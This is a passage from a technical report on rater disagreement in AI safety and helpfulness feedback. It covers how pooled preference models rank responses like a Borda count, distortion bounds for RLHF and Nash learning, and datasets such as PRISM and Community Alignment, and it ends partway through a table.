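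A group that scored every response lower by the same amount would still rank the responses in the same order, and this training method depends on the order. The results therefore suggest that the groups ranked some responses differently, or that one group ranked them more consistently. They don't show that White people's ratings produce a more emotionally aware model by everyone's standards. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against those of two experts, but didn't ask the original groups to judge the trained models. Black participants might have preferred the models trained on their own group's ratings.

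The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement. An average of three people rated each response, and in 85% of cases they disagreed.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rating for each response | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Using every rating also provides more training data, which could explain part of its advantage, and requiring unanimity discards most of the data. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per response. When the minority feels strongly, the average rises but the majority vote stays the same.

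### Do groups use rating scales differently?

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an item's true severity, the severity a rater perceives, and the score the rater gives. Researchers observe only the score, so the paper measures how well a group's scores, from 0 to 4, match a reference that labels items safe or unsafe. The reference is either the verdicts of trained raters who follow written guidelines or the scores of everyone outside the group. The paper calls a group whose scores match the reference well "responsive to severity," and this responsiveness has two parts.

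Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one:

discrimination = Σ P(score = s, if unsafe) × P(score below s, if safe)

Ordering measures whether each step up the scale makes an unsafe label more likely. Suppose 10% of the items that a group scores 0 are unsafe according to the reference, followed by 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for scores 1 to 4. For every pair of scores, the difference is the percentage at the higher score minus the largest percentage at or below the lower one. Ordering is the sum of these differences divided by the largest possible sum, and here it equals 0.67. If the percentages were 10, 50, 50, 50 and 90, items scored 1, 2 or 3 would be equally likely to be unsafe, and ordering would fall to 0.53.

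Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to data from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), in which 637 people judged 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. When the guidelines were the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores, although they discriminated between safe and unsafe images about as well as other groups. When the other raters were the reference, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines cover harms to marginalized groups that the average rater misses.

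Differences in how raters use the scale can't easily explain these patterns on their own. On sexual images, Latinx raters had the lowest ordering score of the five ethnic groups, 0.34, and White raters had the highest, 0.45. But Latinx raters had the second-highest score on violent images and were among the most responsive to images that showed bias. If they used the scale loosely in general, their scores should have been lower for all three kinds of image, so they probably perceived some sexual images differently from the people who wrote the guidelines.

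The paper's other data set contains toxicity ratings for 107,620 comments, and raters could be compared only with other raters. Groups for whom religion was important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower ordering scores, while raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. A low score could mean that religious raters found different comments toxic, or that they used the middle of the scale unevenly. Mishra and colleagues recommend reading the comments to find out which, and warn against using low scores to exclude a group.

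### Larger differences within groups

Most of the disagreement about harm is between people in the same group. In the image study, a woman's rating exceeded a man's with a probability of 0.55 (0.5 would mean no difference). A Black rater's rating exceeded a White rater's with a probability of 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and the gap between the youngest and oldest raters was negligible (0.503). When people predicted how harmful others would find an image, the gender and ethnic gaps shrank, with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.53. All of these differences were statistically significant, but with about 32,000 responses, even tiny differences would be.

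Agreement among all raters was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Men agreed with one another slightly less (0.238) than they agreed with women (0.243). Some combinations of traits showed larger differences, such as Black raters aged 18 to 27, who agreed with one another 39% more than they agreed with everyone else. In the toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, agreement within groups was somewhat higher, from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, but still far from consensus.

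In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) reduced differences in how people used the rating scale by giving an example for each end. They asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 requests from 0, as harmful as asking about the weather in Seattle, to 100, as harmful as asking how to traffic children across borders. Most requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

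Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never explain much of the total, because most of the variation comes from differences between requests. They also tested 13 traits on only 100 people. Thirteen random numbers would explain about 13% of the differences between 100 people's average ratings, so part of the 2% may be due to chance.

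People evidently differ in stable ways that age, politics and education barely capture. Given 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted the other 50 with an average error of 20 points, compared with 25 points when it was given the average ratings of all participants instead. Some of this improvement could come from how people use the scale, since GPT-4.1 might learn that a person rarely gives ratings above 60 without learning anything about what that person finds harmful.

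### What PRISM participants valued and how they rated responses

PRISM, the source of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's findings about guardrails, also links what people say they want from AI to their ratings of real responses. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants wrote about how AI should behave and rated the importance of several qualities on a slider. Most then had about six conversations with AI, two on subjects they chose, two about their values and two about something controversial. For each opening message, they rated up to four responses from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." They continued with the model they liked best and afterwards rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing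 it.

| Quality | Median importance in the survey | Median importance when choosing a response |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 97 | 84 |
| Helpfulness | 97 | 88 |
| Safety | 92 | 79 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 53 | 72 |

Nearly everyone called accuracy and helpfulness important, but opinions varied widely on whether an AI should reflect the user's values. Safety scored 13 points lower in the conversations than in the survey, the same drop as accuracy. People who called safety important in the survey were only somewhat more likely to say it had influenced their choices. The correlation between the two answers was 0.30, the strongest for any quality in the study, and means that one explains about 9% of the variation in the other.

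People may have been sincere about safety despite this weak connection. Someone who gives harm a large weight but asks for a recipe and sees four harmless answers has no harm to weigh when choosing among them. Kirk and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that participants may have found none of the responses safe or had trouble stating their preferences in the abstract.

Group comparisons are also difficult because participants chose their own topics. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. But rankings based on 100 random people varied a lot by chance, and several regional samples were not much larger. Refusals lowered ratings, as they did on Chatbot Arena, but refusals, formatting and length together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

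The scores bunched at 1, 50 and 100, and some people used far more of the slider than others. Researchers can remove much of these differences in scale use by standardizing each person's scores or using only the order of the responses. Either method also removes any real difference in how satisfied people were overall.

PRISM's data come from November and December 2023, so participants judged models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and their views of AI may have changed since. Researchers still use PRISM, for example to test preference models, because few public data sets link ratings to such detailed information about the raters.

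### Evidence about weights

To compare how much weight groups give to harm, researchers need to measure both the harm people perceive and a choice or overall judgment that depends on it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated the risk, benefit and overall value of 15 out of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or deciding legal cases. Experts perceived less risk and more benefit than the public did, and they also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value. An expert and a member of the public who agreed about the risks could therefore still disagree about whether a use of AI was worthwhile.

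One group can also perceive less risk than another but give it more weight. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the same method with 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The German participants generally gave more cautious assessments. When their overall judgments were predicted from perceived risk and benefit, the coefficients were −0.337 for risk and 0.715 for benefit, a ratio of 0.47 in size. For the Chinese participants, they were −0.463 and 0.484, a ratio of 0.96. Taken at face value, the Chinese participants saw less to worry about but gave perceived risk about twice as much weight relative to benefit as the German participants did. If that held more widely, the stronger preference for safety regulation that Lundgren and Tallberg found in Germany could come from expecting more harm rather than caring more about it.

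However, these were small convenience samples, and the coefficients depend on how each group used the rating scales. People may also rate an idea's risks as low because they like the idea, which would make the coefficients poor measures of weights. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) avoids that problem only because it compares the perceptions themselves. It found that older people perceived more risk and less benefit, so they could prefer stricter assistants even if they weighed harm the same as everyone else.

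The survey of benefit claimants by Dong and colleagues remains better evidence about weights, because it stated the rate of wrongful rejections and had people choose. The main group differences bear on the three sources of disagreement as follows:

| Finding | What it probably reflects |
|---|---|
| Women found more responses toxic and biased than men did (Ali and colleagues) | Perception, at least for responses about gender |
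| Latinx raters departed from safety guidelines mainly on sexual images (Mishra and colleagues) | Mostly perception |
| Religious raters' toxicity scores matched other people's less closely (Mishra and colleagues) | Perception or scale use |
| Some PRISM participants used much more of the slider than others (Kirk and colleagues) | Mostly scale use |
| Experts saw less risk in AI than the public did, and risk affected their judgments less (Brauner and colleagues) | Perception and weights, though scale use could affect both |
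| Benefit claimants would give up more speed than non-claimants to avoid a wrongful rejection (Dong and colleagues) | Weights, mainly the weight on speed |

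## What happens to disagreement when one preference model is trained on everyone?

A preference model trained on everyone's comparisons can favor one assistant even though people value another more highly on average. In the earlier example, assistant X fully answers 20 more of every 100 requests than assistant Y but contributes to 3 more serious harms per 10,000. Everyone in group A has a weight of 0.04 for each answered request and −0.40 for each harm. In a hypothetical mixed population, everyone also has a helpfulness weight of 0.04, but three quarters of people ignore harm and the other quarter have a harm weight of −1.60. The average harm weight is −0.40, as in group A.

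| | Value of X minus value of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, everyone | −0.4 | 40% |
| Mixed population, three quarters who ignore harm | 0.8 | 69% |
| Mixed population, worried quarter | −4.0 | 2% |
| Mixed population, average | −0.4 | 52% |

The average difference in value is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 4.0 = −0.4, so Y is worth more on average by the same amount in both populations. Yet X wins 0.75 × 69% + 0.25 × 2% = 52% of the mixed population's comparisons. A preference model trained on these comparisons would give X a lead of ln(52.2/47.8) = 0.09, and reinforcement learning would push the system toward X. A model trained on group A's comparisons would give Y a lead of 0.4.

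### Why strong preferences count for less

The logit curve flattens at both ends because nobody can choose an option more than 100% or less than 0% of the time. The worried quarter prefers Y five times as strongly as the majority prefers X, but their choices are 48 percentage points from an even split, compared with 19 for the majority. Each worried person therefore has only about two and a half times as much influence as each person in the majority. Because the majority outnumbers them three to one, it has more total influence (3 × 19 = 57, compared with 48).

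Stronger feelings in the worried quarter would hardly change the result. If its harm weight doubled to −3.20, Y's average advantage would grow from 0.4 to 1.6, but X's share of the comparisons would fall only from 52.2% to 51.8%. X would win 51.7% of the comparisons even if the worried quarter never chose it.

Pooling can also distort the exchange rate, by an amount that depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose a developer first estimates the helpfulness weight from pairs with equal harm, where everyone agrees, and gets 0.04. The developer then estimates the harm weight from pairs in which one assistant answers 20 more requests but causes more harm:

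| Extra harms | Group A choosing the more helpful assistant | Mixed population choosing it | Exchange rate fitted to the mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59% | 10.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 52% | 5.9 |
| 6 | 17% | 52% | 3.0 |

Group A's choices give an exchange rate of 10 every time. In the mixed population, almost all of the worried quarter have switched to the safer assistant by the third extra harm, so further harms make no visible difference. The fitted rate therefore falls, which makes people seem least concerned about harm in the comparisons that involve the most of it.

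### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a preference model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by its average chance of beating the other responses, across all voters. The proof assumes that the training data are unlimited and cover every pair equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. The result holds for any "hidden context," meaning information that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the model, such as who the rater is.

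The proof is short. Maximum likelihood chooses scores that no small change could improve. Setting the derivative for response *a* to zero gives

Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(c))) = Σ P(a beats c)

where both sums run over all the other responses *c*. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for *a*, and the right side is the number it actually gets, which is its Borda count apart from a constant. If *a* has a higher score than *b*, the predicted chance of winning is higher for *a* against every third response, and *a* also has a better than even chance against *b*. Its predicted total is therefore higher, and so is its actual total. The usual penalty on very large scores doesn't change the order.

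The Borda count partly reflects how strongly people feel, but less than average utility does. In the mixed population, 75% of people value X more than Y, so X would get 75% of the votes if everyone always voted for the assistant they valued more. X wins only 52% of the noisy comparisons, and its average utility is lower than Y's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's comparisons would teach the assistant to leave this information out, even though it is very valuable to the minority and only a small nuisance to everyone else. They also point out that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the worried quarter objected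 to harmless jokes instead of serious harms, a developer might be glad their influence was capped.

Pooling can also favor compromises that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. A partial answer to a risky request could win in the same way, although people might actually value that compromise.

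The model's ranking can change when people compare a different set of responses, even if their preferences stay the same. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who disagree about two responses. When a third response makes up 2% of the responses in the data, the model ranks one of the original two above the other, and at 4% the order reverses. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up using a voting rule like this even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

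### Why raters could gain by misreporting

Voters can sometimes get a better result under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, and the theorem implies that raters can too. Suppose 100 raters compare a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal, and always pick the response they prefer:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
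| 40 | Partial answer | Full answer | Refusal |
| 15 | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer |

The partial answer wins 140 comparisons, the full answer 130 and the refusal 30. The first 45 raters like the full answer most and the refusal least. If 11 of them falsely say that they prefer the refusal to the partial answer, the partial answer drops to 129 wins and their favorite comes first with 130.

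To exaggerate deliberately, raters would need to know roughly how other people vote, and most paid raters have little reason to find out. An organized group with strong views about AI safety or censorship might. Some groups also have more room to exaggerate than others. In the mixed population, the worried quarter already choose Y 98% of the time, so they can hardly choose it more often. The majority could raise X's share from 52% to 75% by choosing it every time.

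### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a preference model to give each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the scores for response *a* follow a bell curve with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide spread warns the developer that something missing from the data, such as who is judging, affects how people rate the response.

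They tested this on Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without giving the preference models any information about which question the raters had answered. When they trained a bell-curve model on the helpfulness pairs alone, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness pairs alone, but only 53% for both sets together. This drop showed that the combined data contained two conflicting standards.

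They then compared scores for safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a system into giving harmful answers:

| Preference model | Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Standard | Both | 25% | 68% |
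| Bell curve, mean score | Both | 31% | 68% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | Both | 20% | 66% |
| Fixed scores, mean score | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Fixed scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13% | 66% |

All of the improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their scores, which is close to the worst plausible judgment of each response. When responses were ranked by their mean scores instead, the new models did worse than the standard one. A developer who uses the 1st percentile is therefore choosing caution whenever judgments conflict. Under the bell-curve version, that choice also penalizes a response that most people find acceptable and a few people badly need, because its scores are widely spread.

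The bell-curve version doesn't reliably recover average utility either. Bell curves are symmetric, so when only X and Y are compared, whichever assistant wins more than half the time gets the higher mean. X would still score higher than Y in the mixed population.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the standard deviations. One reason is that doubling all of them in the formula above leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The paper solves this by adding information about how likely each response is to exceed two fixed levels of quality.

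### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = highest average utility the system could achieve / average utility it achieves after training

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people get half of what they could have had. A training method's distortion is its worst result over all possible populations.

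The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry formula with the same consistency, β. It looks at one prompt at a time and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit, so the distortion it finds doesn't come from small samples. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

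d = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Without any limit on how far training can change the system, RLHF's distortion is at most d².

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

Distortion is worse when people choose more consistently, because inconsistent choices help show how strong a preference is. Someone who slightly prefers a response sometimes picks the other one, while someone who strongly prefers it almost never does. If everyone always picked their favorite, comparisons would contain no information about how strong their preferences were.

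Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable by constructing a population whose comparisons all split evenly. With β at 5, suppose about 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. No method can find the special response from these people's comparisons, even though its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other.

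If each person makes several comparisons, this bound no longer applies to every possible method, because a method could learn from patterns in one person's choices. It still applies to RLHF, which doesn't use those patterns.

In practice, developers also limit how far training can move a system from its starting point, and this can make RLHF much worse. Suppose raters compare responses A, B and C, but the system can hardly ever produce C, perhaps because C came from a stronger model. Suppose also that β is 5, that 97% of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, and that the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. On average, people value A at 0.19 and B at 0.03. But if nearly all the comparisons are against C, B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins 3.2%, so B gets the higher score. When the system has to choose between A and B, RLHF pushes it toward B.

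In cases like this, the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β. If developers can choose the two responses in each pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, the distortion has no upper limit. The same is true of direct preference optimization, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. Its distortion never exceeds d, which is the best possible guarantee.

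These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a follow-up paper whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner." Distortion also depends on where zero lies on each person's scale, which we can't infer from their choices. If we set β to 4 and count everyone's less preferred assistant as 0, the average utility in the mixed population is 0.25 for Y and 0.15 for X, so choosing X gives a distortion of 1.67. If the majority valued X at 1 and Y at 0.8, instead of 0.2 and 0, they would make the same choices, but the distortion would be only 1.13.

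### Why the target has to be a weighted sum

Even a developer who knew exactly how likely each person was to choose each response would have to decide how to combine their preferences. Shirali and colleagues show that choice data rule out many options. Since only gaps between rewards affect choices, adding 5 to all of one person's rewards shouldn't change a sensible target. Consider two people:

| | Full answer | Refusal |
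|---|---|---|
| First person's reward | 4 | 1 |
| Second person's reward | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 1 |
| Total reward | 4 | 3 |

A developer who wanted to do the best for whoever is worse off would choose the refusal. Adding 5 to both of the second person's rewards makes them 5 for the full answer and 7 for the refusal. The lowest reward is now 4 for the full answer and 1 for the refusal, so the developer would switch to the full answer even though nobody changed their mind. Choosing the response with the highest product of the two people's rewards has the same problem. Choosing by the sum avoids it, because the totals become 9 and 8 and the full answer stays ahead by 1.

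Under mild technical conditions, Shirali and colleagues prove that only affine combinations (weighted sums plus a constant) always avoid this problem. Their proof covers rules that judge a response by people's rewards for that response alone. The Borda count also depends on the other responses, so the proof doesn't cover it. Among weighted sums, they favor the simple average because unequal weights would need special justification.

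*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for adding up utilities. If individuals and society both make consistent choices under uncertainty, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

Neither argument shows how to compare one person's utility with another's. Shirali and colleagues assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If group C's estimated rewards are half as large as group A's only because its choices are noisier, averaging the rewards will still give C's members half as much influence as A's. A developer could make the rule of helping whoever is worse off workable by fixing a common zero point, such as treating a refusal as worth 0 to everyone, but that would be a further assumption about people's welfare that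 their choices couldn't confirm.

### What developers need to know about raters

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. For example, the mixed population chooses X over Y 52% of the time, but so would a population in which everyone valued X 0.09 more than Y. The average reward is higher for Y in the mixed population and for X in the other, but even a billion anonymous comparisons of X and Y would not be enough to tell the two populations apart.

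Linking two choices by the same person helps because, as in choice experiments, repeated choices reveal how much people's preferences vary. Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct direct preference optimization. Their correction adds a term to the predicted choice probability:

P(X preferred to Y) ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × variance

Here σ is the logit curve, and σ″ is its second derivative, which measures how the curve bends. *m* is the average difference in reward, and the variance measures how much that difference varies between people. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the trained system closer to the best policy for the average user.

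The correction can't fix the comparison of X and Y, though, because it accounts for how much people disagree but not for how lopsided the disagreement is. The curve doesn't bend at its midpoint, so for a single pair the correction enlarges the winner's estimated lead without reversing it. In the mixed population, X's estimated lead would grow from 0.09 to about 0.13, although its true average lead is −0.4.

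Developers can recover the average difference in reward exactly if every type of user labels every pair. For example, if three people who ignore harm and one worried person compare X and Y, developers can keep only the unanimous results. The chance that all four choose X is 0.6%, and the chance that all four choose Y is 2.9%. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these chances is −1.6, and dividing it by four people gives the correct average, −0.4. This works because multiplying people's odds adds up their differences in reward.

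The four people agree only 3.5% of the time, so the developer has to throw away more than 96% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the system directly on such labels must discard all the disagreements to reliably reach the right answer. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards. This uses all the data, but the developer has to know each rater's type and pay to train several models.

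The researchers also tested the unanimity method on the language model Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the true average in 89.6% of cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. To get the unanimous labels, the researchers repeatedly drew simulated answers until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

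### When pooling does little damage

If everyone ranks the responses in the same order, pooling preserves that order. When every person values one response more than another, the first is more likely to be chosen over any given alternative, so its Borda count is higher.

Differences in noise alone therefore cause few problems. Suppose half the raters come from group A and half from group C, whose weights are half as large as A's. Of these raters, 43% choose X over Y, and 64% choose an assistant that answers 20 more requests with equal harm. The fitted weights, about 0.030 for helpfulness and −0.30 for harm, lie between the two groups' weights, and the exchange rate is still 10.

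Pooling can also give the correct ranking when people disagree about it, if their disagreement is balanced. If half the population ignored harm and half had a harm weight of −0.80, the average would again be −0.40. X would win 43% of comparisons, so the pooled result would correctly favor Y. For a single pair, pooling gives the wrong ranking only if disagreement is lopsided, as when a small group feels very strongly.

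Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are many responses, pooling people's preferences ranks the responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each. Disagreement about how much harm matters breaks this condition. A person's deviation is then the gap between their harm weight and the average weight, multiplied by the amount of harm, so people disagree more about more harmful responses. Differences in taste unrelated to harm are more likely to satisfy the condition.

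If everyone has the same favorite response, it also has the highest Borda count, so a developer who needs only the best response can tolerate disagreement about the rest. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a related result for a version of Nash learning that can give different groups different responses. With enough data, a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favorite that the system is free to choose. In an experiment that simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method and 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

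### The same problem in choice experiments

An ordinary logit fitted to a whole survey sample would underestimate the worried quarter's concern, just as a preference model does. Mixed logits and latent class models can avoid this if each person makes several choices. Political scientists report average marginal component effects, which also combine people's preferences in a way that readers can misunderstand.

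Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that such an effect can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Imagine assistants that are either accurate or inaccurate, and either strict or permissive about risky questions. People rank the four combinations as follows:

| Share of people | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
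|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Accurate, permissive | Accurate, strict | Inaccurate, permissive | Inaccurate, strict |
| 40% | Accurate, strict | Inaccurate, strict | Accurate, permissive | Inaccurate, permissive |

If two assistants are equally accurate, 60% of people prefer the permissive one. But if the survey draws both assistants at random from the four combinations of accuracy and strictness, and people choose at random when the two are identical, they choose strict assistants 52.5% of the time and permissive ones 47.5%. Strictness therefore has an average effect of +5 percentage points. This happens because the minority care about strictness more than accuracy, so it decides many of their choices, while the majority consider it only when the assistants are equally accurate.

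Defenders of the measure replied that it is meant to show how much a feature changes an option's expected share of the vote, not how many people prefer the feature, so the strength of preferences should matter. Most voters might prefer a candidate who shares their handedness, all else being equal, but this would hardly affect an election in which candidates also differ on taxes and experience. The defenders agree that a positive effect doesn't imply majority support. They add that a typical survey can't reliably estimate the share of people who prefer a feature, because each person sees too few of the possible pairs.

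Both sides are right about what the number means, so the choice of measure depends on the decision. A company could use the average effect to judge whether strictness would win customers from a varied set of competitors. But the average would mislead a developer who wants to follow the majority on whether to make an assistant stricter without changing anything else. In this example, an effect of +5 points could mean that anywhere from 40% to 73% of people prefer strictness when accuracy is equal.

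The effect of strictness also depends on what else varies in the survey. If every assistant were accurate, people would choose strict assistants 45% of the time and permissive ones 55%, so the effect would change from +5 to −10 points without anyone changing their preferences.

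## Do preference models in use lose real differences between people?

A preference model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, so it can overrule a minority that feels strongly. How often this happens depends on how much people disagree and whether their comparisons show it. Two recent studies seem to conflict. One found that people in the same country prefer AI responses with quite different values. The other found that giving each person their own weights didn't help predict their choices.

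### Wide preferences, narrow responses

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked the best of four responses to each of 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations. The researchers prepared three of the responses to fall at the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. The fourth was the standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most requests used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression.

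People scored 1 for choosing the secular or self-expressive response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the other. In every country, people's average scores centered near the middle of both scales, but many people fell in each of the four corners. The researchers also sent the requests to 21 AI models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales.

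Some of the spread among people is noise. Each person answered about 14 requests on these scales, or about seven per scale if the requests were evenly divided. Someone who picked among the three prepared responses at random would usually score between 0.2 and 0.8. The models' scores average over three times as many requests, so they would spread less even if the models varied as much as people do. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of Llama's standard answer, which removes many people who were content with what models already write. But noise can't explain why the models' scores cluster in one corner while people's scores center near the middle.

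This clustering matters for training because people's choices can reveal a disagreement only if the responses differ on the disputed point. In the earlier example, groups A and B weigh harm very differently, but 69% of each group would choose an assistant that answers 20 more requests per 100 and causes equal harm, so even a million such comparisons would reveal nothing about how the groups differ.

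Developers usually get the responses for a comparison by sampling each one independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses this way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time. When they instead asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values," the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't mention traditional or survival values.

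To test whether this affects training, the researchers had GPT-4o choose between responses to PRISM's requests according to one value at a time, such as traditional values, so the data contained a consistent preference by design. Models trained on independently sampled responses barely moved toward the chosen value, even when the responses were PRISM's originals from 21 different models. Models trained on the varied responses from one model beat the original model on that value about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the results, the experiment shows how much the choice of responses matters, but not how well the method would capture real people's values.

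The researchers used varied responses to build Community Alignment, a public data set of comparisons by paid workers in the same five countries:

| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Requests judged by at least 10 people | None | None | 2,582 |

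The overlap in the last row lets researchers compare how different people choose among the same responses. But these responses vary in values such as religion and individualism, and were not designed to vary in how much harm they might cause.

### Splitting rewards into shared and personal parts

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether PRISM and Community Alignment contain personal preferences that a model can learn. They started with Skywork, an existing preference model, and used it to convert each request and response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. Their model gives person *u* the reward

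r_u = e · V(w + d_u)

where *e* is the embedding and V contains a few directions, often eight, along which responses can differ. The directions resemble the attributes in a choice experiment, except that the computer finds them. The shared weights *w* apply to everyone, and *d_u* is person *u*'s departure from them. Each weight can be positive or negative, so one person can like what another dislikes. The researchers fitted everything to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, plus a penalty on large departures. That penalty pulls people toward the average, much as hierarchical Bayes does.

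Setting every *d_u* to zero turns this into an ordinary pooled model. If the personal parts capture real preferences, removing them should worsen predictions on comparisons that weren't used to fit the model.

For Community Alignment, the researchers used 200 people who had each made at least 50 comparisons in English (median 225). The model predicted 67% of unseen choices, compared with 64% for Skywork's own scores. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by 0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole improvement came from the shared part. The result was the same without the penalty on departures, and when the researchers looked only at people with 250 or more comparisons. When they fitted personal parts for 60 new people, predictions were about one percentage point worse after five comparisons and no better after 50. On PRISM, weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices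 no better than weights fitted to someone else.

A null result like this could mean that the method doesn't work, so the researchers also tested it on data with differences they had put there themselves. In one test, they simulated 60 people with different tastes who judged the same responses. In another, they altered PRISM's embeddings so that half the people liked some quality and the other half disliked it just as much.

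| Data | Correct with one direction for everyone | Correct with each person's own direction |
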